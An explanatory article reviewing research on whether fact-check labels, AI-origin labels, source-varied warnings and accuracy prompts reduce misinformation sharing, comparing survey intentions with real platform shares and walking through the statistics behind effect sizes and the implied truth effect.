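# Do Fact-Check Labels and AI Labels Reduce Sharing? Survey Intentions, Real Shares and Spread

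## What the labels say and how sharing is measured

Social media platforms and AI companies attach short notices to content to warn that it may be wrong or to disclose how it was made. Researchers have mostly studied the fact-check label, a notice that fact-checkers judged a specific post false, altered or misleading. Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues (2023), in *Labeling AI-Generated Content*, cite a large literature in which such labels reduced both belief in false posts and sharing of them, but they found little direct evidence about labels on AI-generated material. Platforms and lawmakers have gone ahead with AI labels anyway. The EU's AI Act requires clear labels on deepfakes, and on AI-generated text about matters of public interest, from 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (2026).

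Whether the newer labels reduce sharing depends partly on what a viewer learns from them and partly on what researchers count as sharing.

### One picture, four notices

An AI-generated picture that circulated online in 2023 showed Donald Trump confronting New York police officers as they arrested him. The confrontation never happened. Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling AI-generated media online*, used the scene in their survey experiments, along with other misleading AI images. Suppose a viewer sees it with one of four notices attached.

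A fact-check label means that someone looked into the picture and concluded that the scene is not real. Under Meta's *Content ratings fact-checkers use*, a photorealistic image of an event that did not occur is rated "Altered". The same rating applies to a video slowed down to distort a politician's speech, so the rating alone does not show whether AI was involved. A genuine photograph of another arrest, passed off as this one, would be rated "False".

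An AI-origin label discloses that someone made or altered the content with AI. It does not indicate whether the event shown took place, so viewers may wrongly conclude that it did or that it didn't. In June 2025 Israel's foreign minister shared a video of an attack on Evin Prison in Tehran. Forensic analysts later judged the video probably AI-generated, but an attack on the prison had taken place. An AI-origin label would probably have been accurate, but a viewer who took it to mean that the attack didn't happen would have been mistaken.

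A harm label warns that content could mislead people, regardless of the tool used to make it. It applies to both the arrest picture and a real clip cut to misrepresent an event. Viewers know to be careful but may not know which part is wrong or why.

The general chatbot warning appears in a different setting. If the viewer asks a chatbot whether the arrest happened, a notice near the answer warns that the chatbot can make mistakes. OpenAI's *Does ChatGPT tell the truth?* gives a longer version of this warning and asks users to check important information. The notice is the same whether the answer is right or wrong, so it cannot help the viewer tell which it is.

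| Notice | Verdict on truth? | What it covers | When it appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fact-check label | Yes | One post, plus near-identical copies | After a fact-checker has rated the post |
| AI-origin label | No | Any item the platform recognises as AI-made | Often at upload, if the uploader discloses AI use or the file carries a signal |
| Harm label | A warning of risk, short of a verdict | One item | After someone has judged the risk |
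| General chatbot warning | No | Every answer | Always |

Wittenberg and colleagues trace the difference between AI-origin and harm labels to two goals a platform might have: telling people how content was made and limiting its impact. Both goals call for labeling the arrest picture, which is AI-made and misleading, but only the first calls for labeling a piece of AI art, and only the second a miscaptioned photograph. A platform that wants to tell people how content was made has no reason to discourage them from sharing the art, so for that platform an AI-origin label that didn't change sharing would be a success.

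Real labels are messier than these types. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, uses three for manipulated media. "AI Info" is a plain AI-origin label. "High Risk" goes on digitally altered content that could seriously deceive the public about something important, and "High Risk AI" is the version for content altered with AI. Only Meta's own policy staff can apply the two High Risk labels. They choose posts because of the possible harm, yet the wording can still be about process: one label that Meta put on copies of a suspect audio clip read "This content may have been digitally created or altered to seem real", as the Oversight Board's *Identify and Label AI-Manipulated Audio and Video At-Scale* records. (The Oversight Board is the body that reviews Meta's moderation decisions.)

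An AI-origin label can also take the place of a fact-checker's verdict. Under Meta's rating rules, fact-checkers may not rate media "Altered" if it already carries one of the company's AI labels, though they may still rate a separate false claim in the same post. The arrest picture might therefore carry an "AI Info" label, while a copy not disclosed as AI-generated carries an "Altered" rating from fact-checkers.

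The timing of a label matters as well as its wording. On 15 June 2025, two days into the war between Israel and Iran, a Facebook page that claimed to be a news source posted an AI-generated video of ruined buildings in Haifa. Meta's software put the video in the fact-checkers' queue the same day, but nobody reviewed it. The post drew more than 700,000 views without a label, according to the Oversight Board's *AI-Generated Video in Israel-Iran Conflict*. By the time Meta's policy staff examined it, they thought too many weeks had passed for a label to be relevant.

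A share-time warning is a pop-up that appears after a user presses share and prompts them to continue or cancel. A Community Note is a correction that X users write and rate. X displays it beneath a post once raters who usually disagree find it helpful. Meta has moved to a similar system in the United States and, according to its *Approach to misinformation*, no longer shows fact-check labels there.

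### Three links between a label and spread

Spread means the total views or reshares an item gets, including those that follow from other people's shares. A label can reduce spread by changing viewers' minds about sharing only if three things happen in sequence, and any of them can fail.

The label has to change sharing intention, which is whether people in a study say they would share an item. Some people overlook a small banner, while others notice and believe it but still want to share the picture because it is funny or makes them angry. Wittenberg and colleagues measured belief and sharing separately because accuracy is only one of the things people weigh when deciding what to share.

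The change in what people say they would share then has to appear in sharing behaviour, meaning the shares they actually make, as recorded by a real service. A survey respondent looks at one post, knows that a researcher is asking about it, and has no audience. The same person on a phone may scroll past the label without reading it. Mosleh, Pennycook and Rand (2020) found in *Self-reported willingness to share political news articles in online surveys* that stated willingness correlates with actual sharing on Twitter, which is some reason to trust surveys. But the study compared articles and did not test the effect of a label. The articles people say they would share could also be the ones shared most on Twitter, even if a label that changed survey answers had no effect on Twitter shares.

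Finally, fewer shares have to lead to less spread, which may not happen. One share may reach ten people or a million, so if the people who heed labels have few followers, shares can fall a good deal while views barely change. A recommendation algorithm can also show a post to people whose friends never shared it, and copies of a labelled post may not be labelled. Weeks after the Haifa video was posted, the Oversight Board found several versions of it on Meta's platforms, none of them labelled.

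Platforms can also reduce spread without affecting the first two links. Once fact-checkers rate a post "False" or "Altered", Meta may show it to far fewer people and stop recommending it, according to its page *How fact-checking works*. The High Risk labels don't lead to demotion. Users who try to reshare a post with one see a pop-up, but Meta does not otherwise limit the post's reach, according to the Oversight Board's *Protest Footage Paired With Pro-Duterte Chants*. So when views of a fact-checked post collapse on Facebook, the label may have caused all of the drop or none of it. Measuring the label's effect requires a comparison in which demotion is the same with and without the label.

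### Five measures of sharing

Researchers disagree about how well warnings work. *Evaluation Metrics for Misinformation Warning Interventions* (Zubairu, Abdou and Matrawy, 2025) attributes much of this disagreement to the lack of standard measures. The five measures below are in common use or would be desirable, and are ordered from least to most closely related to spread.

The weakest measure is a rating of willingness, in which respondents say how likely they would be to share the post, usually on a scale of about five points. Ratings are easy to collect and pick up small shifts in attitude, but they don't show when willingness leads to actual sharing. Someone who moves from "unlikely" to "very unlikely" lowers the average, even though they would not have shared the post anyway.

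A yes or no question forces respondents to decide, and the result is a percentage that readers can interpret directly. Some studies add a "maybe" option, and the analyst then has to decide how to count it. Either way, respondents face no consequences for their answer. The question is also artificial because it makes everyone consider sharing a post that most people would have ignored.

In a simulated feed, participants scroll through a mock social media page and click share on any post they want to share. Posts and their labels have to compete for attention. However, the participant's own network is absent, so no friend will see the share, and nobody will reply to it or think less of the participant for it.

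A share logged on a real service is actual sharing behaviour, but the log leaves out shares that the service cannot detect, such as a screenshot sent through a messaging app. It also counts a share to ten followers the same as a share to a million, and it does not show why a person chose not to share. Zubairu and colleagues caution that factors unrelated to the warning can influence sharing rates, and that a fall in sharing need not mean anyone's beliefs have changed.

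The strongest measure is the size of the whole chain of reshares, including the views each reshare brought. It comes closest to what most people worry about with misinformation. But the count for one post can miss copies that other users upload separately. The Haifa video, for example, seems to have started on TikTok, and similar posts appeared on Facebook, Instagram and X. Chains also vary enormously in size, with a few items collecting most of the views, so an average over a modest number of posts is very noisy.

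Meta's *Labeling AI Content* reports how often the company's "AI Info" label appeared on users' screens and how often users clicked on it. These figures show whether people had a chance to see the label, but they don't measure whether people shared the post.

All five measures can be applied to true items as well as false ones. This is essential for AI-origin labels, which also go on accurate material. Sharing discernment is the difference between how readily people share true items and how readily they share false ones. A label that reduced sharing of both by the same amount would not change discernment.

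### Random assignment, effects and intervals

Even a good measure of sharing does not by itself show whether labels affect it. Fact-checkers give priority to false posts that are going viral, so someone who compared labelled and unlabelled posts on Facebook might find that the labelled ones had more shares and wrongly conclude that labels encourage sharing. Random assignment removes this problem. A computer decides by chance who sees the label, so the two groups are alike on average in politics, age, habits and everything else. Any difference in sharing beyond what chance would produce must then come from the label.

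In a hypothetical experiment, two thousand people see the arrest picture, half with a harm label and half without, and rate their willingness to share it from 1 to 5. The average is 2.4 without the label and 2.2 with it. The estimated treatment effect, the difference the label causes in the outcome, is therefore −0.2 points.

Is 0.2 points a lot? That depends on how much people's answers normally vary, and different studies use different scales. Researchers often divide the effect by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely answers scatter around their average. If the standard deviation here is 1.25 points, the effect is

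−0.2 / 1.25 = −0.16 SD.

Expressing effects in standard deviations (SD) lets readers compare results from a five-point scale with results from a seven-point scale. As a rough guide, an effect of 0.16 SD is small, meaning the two groups' answers would overlap almost entirely.

The estimate also contains luck, because another two thousand people would have given slightly different averages. A 95% confidence interval expresses this. If researchers ran the experiment many times and computed an interval each time, about 95 in 100 of those intervals would contain the true effect. With 1,000 people in each group, the standard error (the typical size of the chance error in the estimate) is about √(1/1000 + 1/1000) ≈ 0.045 SD. The interval extends 1.96 standard errors to either side:

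−0.16 ± 1.96 × 0.045, or roughly −0.25 to −0.07 SD.

The interval excludes zero, so researchers would call the effect statistically significant. With only 100 people in each group, the same estimate would have an interval from about −0.44 to +0.12, which is compatible with no effect or with one nearly three times as large as the estimate. Readers often take a non-significant result as proof that a label does nothing, which is a mistake when the interval is this wide.

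The arithmetic is simpler with a yes-or-no question. If 300 of 1,000 people say they would share the unlabelled picture and 250 of 1,000 say they would share the labelled one, the treatment effect is −5 percentage points, which is a relative reduction of one sixth, or about 17%. Both figures are correct, but the relative reduction sounds much more impressive.

The confidence interval accounts only for chance differences in who took part, not for whether a rating corresponds to a share. In the example, the average could have fallen by 0.2 points because 200 of the 1,000 people who saw the label moved from 2 to 1. The treatment effect would be the same if 50 people had moved from 5 to 1. In the first case the label probably prevented no shares, because those 200 people were unlikely to share the picture anyway. In the second it may have prevented as many as 50.

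## Fact-check labels in survey experiments

Most experiments on fact-check labels resemble the hypothetical one about the arrest picture, except that participants see a series of posts instead of one. Nearly all the results on sharing come from asking participants whether they would share a post. The one exception among the experiments below is a trial that counted likes in a simulated feed.

### The average effect

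Martel and Rand (2024), in *Fact-checker warning labels are effective even for those who distrust fact-checkers*, pooled 21 experiments with 14,133 participants. They ran the experiments in the United States in 2021 and 2022, according to the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy's *Online Fact-Checker Labels Work* (2024). Participants rated the accuracy of each headline in ten experiments and how likely they would be to share it in the other eleven. The headlines were a mix of true and false news, some favourable to Democrats and some to Republicans. In sixteen of the experiments each person saw 12 headlines from a pool of 108, and the researchers recruited through eight online panels, so the result doesn't depend on one panel's members. In the other five, people saw 24 or 36 headlines. The treatment group saw labels similar to Facebook's on most of the false headlines, and the control group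 saw none.

The labels reduced belief in false headlines by 27.6% and willingness to share them by 24.7%. Both are relative reductions.

In an earlier experiment, *The Implied Truth Effect*, Pennycook, Bear and colleagues (2020) asked 1,568 people whether they would consider sharing political headlines on Facebook. Without labels, people said yes to 29.8% of the false headlines. With the word "FALSE" stamped in red across the picture, they said yes to 16.1%, a relative reduction of 46%. One likely reason for the larger effect is that the researchers excluded anyone who said they would never share political content. Labels cannot reduce sharing among such people, so including them would lower the average effect. The screening makes the sample more relevant to misinformation on Facebook, but the result does not apply to all users.

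Labels could work on average but fail among conservatives, who in the United States share more misinformation and trust fact-checkers less. Labels might have no effect on them, or might make them believe the headline more (a "backfire effect"). Martel and Rand therefore measured trust in fact-checkers with eight questions, which they first tested on a separate sample of 1,000 people. Republicans trusted fact-checkers less than Democrats did, and the gap was wider among people who knew more about how news is produced and scored higher on analytic thinking.

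Even among the most distrustful participants, labels reduced belief by 12.9% and willingness to share by 16.7%. The effect on belief was about half the average, and the effect on sharing was about two thirds of the average. MIT Sloan's *Warning labels from fact checkers work* (2024) reports that the effect held in the bottom quarter of the trust scale and that the researchers saw no sign of backfire.

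### What makes a label stronger or weaker

Martel and Rand (2023) review earlier research in *Misinformation warning labels are widely effective*. They conclude that labels generally work across party lines and that the size of the effect depends on the label's design and on what it is attached to.

Two experiments by Pennycook and colleagues suggest how much a label's design might matter. Before using the red stamp, they tested Facebook's original tag, which read "Disputed by 3rd Party Fact-Checkers", on 5,271 people. The tag lowered the average accuracy rating of false headlines from 0.220 to 0.187 on a scale from 0 to 1. Its effect on sharing intention was not statistically significant. Many participants may have overlooked the tag or not understood it.

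However, the stamp may not fully explain the stronger result. Participants in the later experiment also got an explanation of what the labels meant, and the sample included only people willing to share political content. They were asked only about sharing, whereas participants in the earlier experiment rated each headline's accuracy immediately before the sharing question. Rating accuracy first probably made the control group more careful too, which reduced the measured effect of the label.

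Oeldorf-Hirsch and colleagues (2020) also reported a null result for fact-check labels. Null results like these fit better with a real but small average effect, which a faint label or an awkward question order could hide, than with the idea that any notice from a fact-checker works.

*On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information from Politically Congruent and Incongruent* (He, Horne and Nevo, 2026) cites several experiments in which labels worked better when they gave more detail about the fact-check or about how the label came to be applied, though it says that design plays a small role. It also cites survey experiments in which Facebook's and Twitter's labels had weaker effects on Republicans, and evidence that the benefits of a warning may not last.

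Pennycook and colleagues found that labels reduced people's intention to share false headlines even when the headlines favored their own side. Sharing intention fell from 33.7% to 16.7% for false headlines that suited the participant's politics, and from 26.0% to 14.7% for those that didn't. Sharing intention was higher for congenial headlines to begin with, but the relative reduction was also slightly larger. *Partisan Fact-Checkers' Warnings Can Effectively Correct Individuals' Misbeliefs About Political Misinformation* (2025) reports a similar pattern for belief: corrections worked better on congenial misinformation, and fact-checkers of either political leaning reduced false beliefs. Conservatives responded especially well to fact-checkers from the other side.

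### Who gives the warning

A platform could put its own name on a warning, or that of its users or an AI system, instead of a fact-checker's. Yaqub and colleagues (2020) found that warnings from fact-checkers deterred people from sharing false stories more than warnings from news media, the public or AI did. Horne (2024), in *Does the Source of a Warning Matter?*, describes that result and reports a different one. (An AI warning in these experiments is an AI tool's verdict that a post is false. It is not an AI-origin label.)

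Horne randomly assigned 2,049 Facebook and Twitter users to see no labels or to see labels from one of four sources. Each person viewed eight posts, four of them false, and every false post in the treatment groups carried a label. The effects on sharing intention below are converted from Horne's scores to a five-point scale:

| Source of warning | Change in sharing intention (points out of 5) | 95% interval |
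|---|---|---|
| Fact-checkers | −0.14 | −0.24 to −0.05 |
| Platform | −0.14 | −0.24 to −0.04 |
| AI tool | −0.14 | −0.23 to −0.04 |
| Other users | −0.09 | −0.19 to +0.01 |

Only the warning from other users had no statistically significant effect. The difference between its effect and that of the fact-checkers' warning could easily be due to chance, so this result doesn't show that people ignore other users. All four effects are small, partly because few people wanted to share the posts anyway. The control group's average for false posts was only about 1.4 on the same scale, and Horne did not screen out people who rarely share.

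The source of the warning made more difference to trust. AI warnings reduced trust in false posts slightly more than other warnings overall, and clearly more among people who distrusted news organisations. This is a reason to use AI warnings on platforms whose users distrust journalists, provided the warnings are accurate.

Experiments by He and colleagues show why that condition matters. In the experiments, 705 people rated headlines, questioned a chatbot about them and rated them again. The researchers set up the chatbots to lean left or right. Participants' trust in the headlines moved towards the chatbot's verdict even when the chatbot leaned the other way politically or its verdict was wrong. The researchers measured trust, so the experiments don't show how much sharing would have changed.

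Two recent trials of warnings based on other users' reports found larger effects than Horne did. In *Intervening and reducing sharing of false cancer treatments on social media*, Lazard, Lake and colleagues (2026) showed 1,051 American adults two invented posts. One promoted the fruit soursop as a cancer cure stronger than chemotherapy, and the other said vegetables such as garlic and leeks had cured a woman's metastatic breast cancer. About half the participants saw a notice on each post saying how many people had flagged it as false and potentially harmful. They also read that the platform would take down a post for review once enough people flagged it.

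Average willingness to share fell from 1.94 to 1.53 on a five-point scale, an effect of 0.38 SD. The percentage of participants who would share either post through any channel fell from 32% to 17%. That is a large change for a notice not backed by an expert. But the treatment combined a warning with a removal policy, and the removal policy might have discouraged sharing by itself.

In a follow-up trial, Lazard, Avendaño-Galdamez and colleagues (2026, *User Interface Designs to Address Cancer Misinformation*) recruited 294 people who had had cancer or cared for someone with it. In each of five sessions, participants scrolled through a simulated feed of 80 posts, two of which made false claims about cancer treatment. One group saw a warning with the count of flags and the removal policy, another saw a plain warning, and a control group saw no warning. The plain warning worked at least as well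 as the more detailed one. Willingness to share averaged 1.57 with the plain warning, 1.75 with the count and policy, and 2.33 with no warning.

The researchers also recorded what participants clicked in the feed. Participants liked 10% of the false cancer posts without a warning, 3% with the count and 1% with the plain version. The size of the reduction varied between sessions, and liking a post in a mock feed is different from sharing it.

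### False posts without a label

Fact-checkers can examine only a fraction of what people post, and they never checked the Haifa video. If users know that a platform labels false posts, they may take a missing label as a sign that a post is true. Pennycook and colleagues call this the implied truth effect.

The inference can be perfectly rational. Suppose a reader thinks a headline has probability *p* of being true, and believes that fact-checkers examine a fraction *c* of all headlines and never make mistakes. A true headline never gets a "false" label, while a false one escapes with probability 1 − *c*. By Bayes' rule, the probability that an unlabelled headline is true is

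*p* / [*p* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *c*)].

If a reader thinks that half of all headlines are true, and that fact-checkers examine half of all headlines and label the false ones, the reader's estimate of the probability that an unlabelled headline is true should rise from 0.50 to 0.67. If the reader thinks that fact-checkers examine only 5% of headlines, it should rise to 0.51. Pennycook and colleagues' model allows for mistakes by fact-checkers, and they find that unlabelled headlines still gain credibility.

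Both of their experiments showed the effect. In the first, where half of the false headlines carried a warning, the average accuracy rating of unlabelled false headlines rose from 0.220 to 0.229. This increase was tiny, but about a third as large as the effect of the warning itself. Of the participants asked about unlabelled headlines, 21.5% thought fact-checkers had verified them.

In the second experiment, 12 of 16 false headlines carried the red stamp. Participants said they would consider sharing 36.2% of the unlabelled false headlines, compared with 29.8% of false headlines in the control group. The difference was smaller for true headlines, none of which were labelled, at 44.5% compared with 40.9% in the control group.

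The labels still did more good than harm in that experiment. Averaged over labelled and unlabelled items, sharing intention for false headlines was about 21%, down from 29.8%. Sharing discernment, the gap in sharing intention between true and false headlines, roughly doubled from 11 to 23 percentage points. But three quarters of the false headlines had a label, far more than a platform could expect to cover. Labels would increase the overall sharing of false headlines if they covered fewer than about 32% of them, assuming the two effects stayed the same size at every level of coverage.

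In practice, the harm from missing labels should shrink as coverage falls, because the formula implies that readers who know coverage is low will infer little from a missing label. The danger arises when readers overestimate how much fact-checkers examine. If a platform checks 5% of headlines but its users believe it checks half, average belief in false headlines would rise from 0.50 to about 0.63, because belief in the unchecked 95% would rise to 0.67. Telling users how little has been checked might therefore matter as much as adding labels.

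As another remedy, Pennycook and colleagues tested marking some true headlines "TRUE" as well, which makes it clear that unlabelled headlines are unchecked. Sharing intention for unlabelled false headlines fell to 26.9%, slightly below the control group's figure, according to MIT News' *The catch to putting warning labels on fake news*. However, fact-checkers would have to spend time on true stories that they could have spent on false ones.

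Some later experiments provide little evidence about the size of the implied truth effect. Horne labelled every false post, so there were no unlabelled ones to measure. The follow-up cancer trial included helpful posts without warnings, and participants liked 27% of them. But that figure combines all three groups, so it cannot show whether warnings elsewhere in the feed made a difference. Labels on AI-generated images raise a similar concern about unlabelled images.

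### Why a verdict deters sharing

People might share a labelled post less because they no longer believe it. The label might instead remind them to consider accuracy, which they often neglect when deciding what to share. Or they might still believe the post but worry about looking foolish or dishonest to their friends.

There is good evidence that people's willingness to share a claim depends partly on whether they believe it. *Hedging, ambiguity, and the rejection of misinformation* found that Chinese readers were more willing to share a false claim when they had misjudged it as true. This is a correlation, and judging each claim first may have made readers pay more attention to accuracy than usual. The implied truth effect is stronger evidence because it comes from random assignment. People became more willing to share an unlabelled headline when they had reason to think it had been verified.

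However, belief only partly explains willingness to share. In Horne's experiment, trust in a post and willingness to share it correlated at only about 0.3. AI warnings reduced trust more than fact-checkers' warnings did, but the two had almost the same effect on sharing intention.

Reminding people to think about accuracy can reduce their intention to share, even without a fact-check verdict. The review *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes* describes an experiment by Xue and colleagues with 1,393 participants, in which a label with such a reminder made people less willing to share health misinformation. But a reminder cannot account for most of what Pennycook and colleagues found with the red stamp. They told everyone, including the control group, that fact-checkers had examined most of the headlines, so all participants already had a reason to think about accuracy.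 Participants also became more willing to share the unlabelled false headlines, when they should have become less willing if labels worked mainly by making people more careful in general.

The evidence that labels reduce sharing because people care about their reputation comes largely from people who distrust fact-checkers. Someone who thinks a fact-checker is biased may still expect friends to take the label seriously. Among Martel and Rand's most distrustful participants, labels reduced sharing intention more than belief, whereas in the full sample the effect on belief was slightly larger. Martel's 2023 thesis, *Are Fact-checks Effective Even for Those Who Distrust Fact-checkers?*, reports an earlier analysis of 21 experiments, in which distrust weakened the effect on belief but there was no evidence that it weakened the effect on sharing. The comparison is suggestive at best, since different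 people answered the belief and sharing questions, and Martel and Rand's later analysis found a smaller effect on sharing among the distrustful. The MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy lists other possible explanations, including that some Republicans express distrust in surveys as a political gesture and don't really feel it.

If labels reduced sharing mainly because people worry about their reputation, they should deter public sharing more than private sharing. The first cancer trial allows a rough test because participants said which channels they would use. The percentage who would repost on their profile fell from 25% to 13%, the largest drop in percentage points. But the percentage who would share by email fell just as sharply in relative terms, from 8% to 4%, and the percentage who would share by text message fell nearly as much. This gives little support to the idea that a public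 audience makes the difference, although sending a friend a false cancer cure could be embarrassing too.

A better test would vary who can see the share while keeping the post and label the same, and would also measure belief. None of these experiments did that. The result would matter outside surveys, since a label that works by embarrassing the sharer should reduce sharing less in a private chat where the recipient never sees the label.

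## Survey answers compared with real sharing

In Martel and Rand's experiments, fact-check labels lowered people's stated willingness to share false headlines by about a quarter. Real shares might fall by as much, by much less, or hardly at all. Two kinds of evidence help narrow this down. The first compares the headlines people say they would share with the headlines Twitter users did share. The second comes from trials, in surveys and on live platforms, of accuracy prompts, which are short messages reminding people to consider whether news is accurate.

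### Popular headlines in surveys and on Twitter

Mosleh and colleagues used answers from 993 people in the control groups of two earlier experiments. These participants, who saw no labels, were workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. For each political headline, the researchers calculated the percentage of participants who said they would consider sharing it. They then searched Twitter for tweets from January 2016 to early March 2019 that contained all the words of the headline, and counted those tweets and their retweets.

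Headlines that more participants said they would share did get more shares on Twitter. The correlation across 67 headlines was 0.44, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one. A rise of 20 percentage points in stated willingness went with about ten times as many shares. (These figures come from the paper's abstract. The results section gives 0.47 and 17 points, a difference too small to matter here.)

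The tenfold figure depends on a logarithmic scale. Share counts are so uneven that a few headlines would dominate any calculation with the raw numbers, so the researchers replaced each count with its base-10 logarithm. On that scale 10 shares becomes 1, 100 becomes 2 and 1,000 becomes 3, and each step up means multiplying by ten. The fitted line rises by one step for every 20 points of willingness, so a rise of *d* points multiplies the expected number of shares by

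10^(*d*/20).

A rise of 10 points therefore goes with about 3.2 times as many shares, and a rise of one point with about 12% more.

The "ten times as many" figure mostly reflects how widely share counts vary, so the relationship is weaker than it suggests. A correlation of 0.44 means that stated willingness accounts for about 19% of the variation in the logarithm of shares (0.44 squared). If both measures followed a bell curve, someone using the survey to guess which of two randomly chosen headlines got more shares would be right about 65% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss.

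On a log scale, a rise from 10 shares to 100 also counts the same as a rise from 10,000 to 100,000, although the larger rise adds a thousand times as many shares. Survey answers could therefore rank ordinary headlines fairly well and still fail to predict the few that go viral.

Mosleh and colleagues checked whether other factors explained the correlation. True headlines were more popular than false ones both in the survey and on Twitter, which could have produced a correlation by itself, but the relationship held after they accounted for truth. It also held after they accounted for familiarity, using the 57 headlines with that data, which makes it less likely that participants simply picked headlines they had already seen many times.

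### What a correct ranking leaves open

Other papers, including *Moralization and extremism robustly amplify myside sharing*, use this correlation to justify asking hypothetical questions about sharing. That is reasonable for learning which posts appeal to people, but the correlation doesn't show that survey answers can identify who shares or estimate how much an intervention reduces sharing.

The correlation cannot show whether the people who say they would share a headline are the ones who actually share it, because the researchers surveyed one group of people and counted the tweets of another. Suppose 40% of participants said they would share one headline and 20% said they would share another, and Twitter users shared the first twice as often. All of those shares could still have come from people who would have said no in the survey. Mosleh and colleagues acknowledge that they can draw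 no conclusions about individuals.

The slope also cannot be used to estimate the size of a label's effect, because it describes how an appealing headline differs from a dull one. Those headlines differ in topic, in who posted them and in what else was in the news that day, and a label changes none of these. For example, the red "FALSE" stamp in the implied truth experiment lowered willingness to share by 13.7 percentage points. The formula above would wrongly convert that into a 79% fall in real shares, far larger than the 46% fall in the survey itself. Mosleh and colleagues also caution against such inferences.

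Evidence about individuals has to come from studies that link people's survey answers to their accounts. Mosleh and colleagues describe one by Guess and colleagues, who matched survey responses to social media profiles during the 2016 US presidential election. How often people said they tweeted correlated at 0.47 with how often they did, and people who reported tweeting once a day tweeted 1.23 times a day on average. On Facebook the correlation was 0.38, and people tended to greatly overestimate how much they shared. Surveys can therefore identify frequent posters to some extent, but remembering how often one posts is different from predicting whether one would share a particular picture.

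Two other studies come closer to measuring real behaviour, but neither shows how often people shared the specific items they had said they would share. *Motivations to connect with like-minded audiences increase partisan sharing on social media* counted the links to political news sites that survey panel members posted on Twitter. This shows that linking answers to accounts is feasible, but the outcome was the number of links to each kind of site. *Who shares fake news on social media?*, a study of vaccine and infertility claims in sub-Saharan Africa, analyses intentions and actual sharing separately. It relates each to traits such as age, trust and vaccine knowledge, and does not give the fraction of intentions that people carried out.

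In a direct test, researchers would ask people whether they would share certain posts and later put the same posts in their feeds, with a label for a randomly chosen half. Accuracy prompts allow a rougher test, since researchers have tried much the same treatment in surveys and on social media.

### Accuracy prompts in surveys

An accuracy prompt reminds people to think about accuracy without judging any particular post, for example by asking them to rate one unrelated headline or telling them that most people think it important to share only accurate news. The idea is that people often share things without considering whether they are true. In *Shifting attention to accuracy can reduce misinformation online*, Pennycook, Epstein and colleagues (2021) report that only 15.7% of Republicans in their survey thought a false headline about migrants arrested with suicide vests was accurate, but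 51.1% of Republicans said they would consider sharing it.

Pennycook and Rand (2022), in *Accuracy prompts are a replicable and generalizable approach*, pooled 20 of their group's survey experiments, with 26,863 participants. On a scale from 0 to 1, average willingness to share false headlines was 0.341 without an accuracy prompt. Prompts lowered it by 0.034, or 10%, and had no significant effect on willingness to share true headlines.

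The same answers give a much larger percentage if the outcome is sharing discernment, the gap between true and false headlines. Discernment rose by 72%, but that percentage is large because the gap was only 0.053 to begin with and grew by 0.038. Anyone comparing prompts with other interventions needs to know which of the two percentages they are reading.

A replication by a different group gave weaker support. *How Accurate Are Accuracy-Nudge Interventions?* (Roozenbeek, Freeman and van der Linden, 2021) found no significant effect on discernment among its first 701 participants. After the group recruited another 882, the pooled data showed a small but significant improvement. The effect is probably real but small enough to go undetected in a survey of several hundred people.

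### Accuracy prompts on Twitter and Facebook

In the first test on a live platform, Pennycook and colleagues sent private messages to 5,379 Twitter users who had shared links to Breitbart or Infowars, two right-leaning sites that fact-checkers rate as highly untrustworthy. The message asked the user to rate the accuracy of one non-political headline. The researchers randomly assigned the day each user received it, so they could compare users who had just received the message with those who had not yet received it.

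The outcome was the quality of the news sites that users linked to in the next 24 hours. Fact-checkers rated the sites from 0 to 1, with Infowars at 0.02 and the *New York Times* at 0.93. Users averaged 0.34 before the message, which raised their average by 0.007. This is a 2.1% increase, or 4.8% excluding days on which a user would not have tweeted anyway. Quality improved in retweets without comment, which presumably take the least thought, but not in posts that users had put more work into.

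Sharing discernment on Twitter was 2.8 times higher after the message, compared with 2.0 and 2.4 times higher in two of the same paper's surveys. The similarity between the survey and Twitter results is largely superficial because the surveys compared true and false headlines, whereas the Twitter measure compared counts of links to mainstream sites and to fake or hyperpartisan ones. All three multiples were also calculated from small starting gaps, so a slight change in those gaps would alter the multiples a lot.

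*Reducing misinformation sharing at scale using digital accuracy prompt ads* (Lin, Garro and colleagues, 2024) reports two much larger trials that used advertisements. On Facebook, a team at Meta randomly assigned 33,043,471 American users to see either ordinary ads or accuracy prompts in place of a few of them. The researchers recorded whether each user shared any misinformation in the hour after the first prompt. They counted a post as misinformation if fact-checkers, a representative panel of users or Meta's software had flagged it.

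The prompt reduced the number of people who shared misinformation in that hour by 1.8%. Nearly all of the effect came from the 6.5% of users who had shared misinformation in the previous week. Among them, the reduction was 2.6% (95% interval roughly 0.8% to 4.4%). Over the full three weeks, in which users in the treatment group saw an average of 3.2 prompts, the researchers detected no effect. The effect of a single reminder apparently wears off soon after the user closes the app.

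The Twitter trial tested whether frequent reminders work better. Academic researchers ran three experiments on 75,763 active users who had recently shared low-quality or questionable content. The users they reached saw about three reminders a day for at least eight days. In two experiments, the researchers counted retweets with links to low-quality news sites. In the third, on mostly Canadian users, they counted hashtags linked to an anti-vaccination protest in Ottawa, an even looser stand-in for misinformation.

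Sharing of this material fell by 3.7% among everyone assigned to see the prompts, but Twitter delivered the ads to only about 60% of them. If the prompts had no effect on people who never saw one, they reduced sharing by about 6.3% among those who did, with an interval from 2.3% to 10.1%.

Those figures exclude a fourth experiment, which covered 81,290 less active users who had shared low-quality links in the past but not recently. It found no significant effect. With all four experiments pooled, the estimated reduction is 0.8%, and the interval includes zero. Lin and colleagues argue that prompts can help only people who would otherwise share misinformation, and the Facebook results support this. The 3.7% estimate is for a targeted campaign, so we shouldn't expect as large an effect from showing prompts to everyone.

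### Why the percentages are hard to compare

| Test | Outcome | Period | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 survey experiments | Average willingness to share false headlines | Straight after the prompt | −10% |
| Twitter messages | Average quality of news sites linked | 24 hours | +2.1% or +4.8% |
| Facebook ads, recent sharers | Chance of sharing any flagged post | 1 hour | −2.6% |
| Twitter ads, recent sharers | Number of low-quality links or protest hashtags | 8 to 22 days | −3.7%, or −6.3% among those reached |

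The 2.6% and 10% figures measure different things, so comparing them doesn't show that people do about a quarter of what they say. An average rating can fall without preventing a single share, as in the arrest-picture example. The chance that a user shares at least one flagged post can stay the same even if the user goes from sharing five to sharing one. A rise in the average quality of linked sites doesn't show how many false posts users held back.

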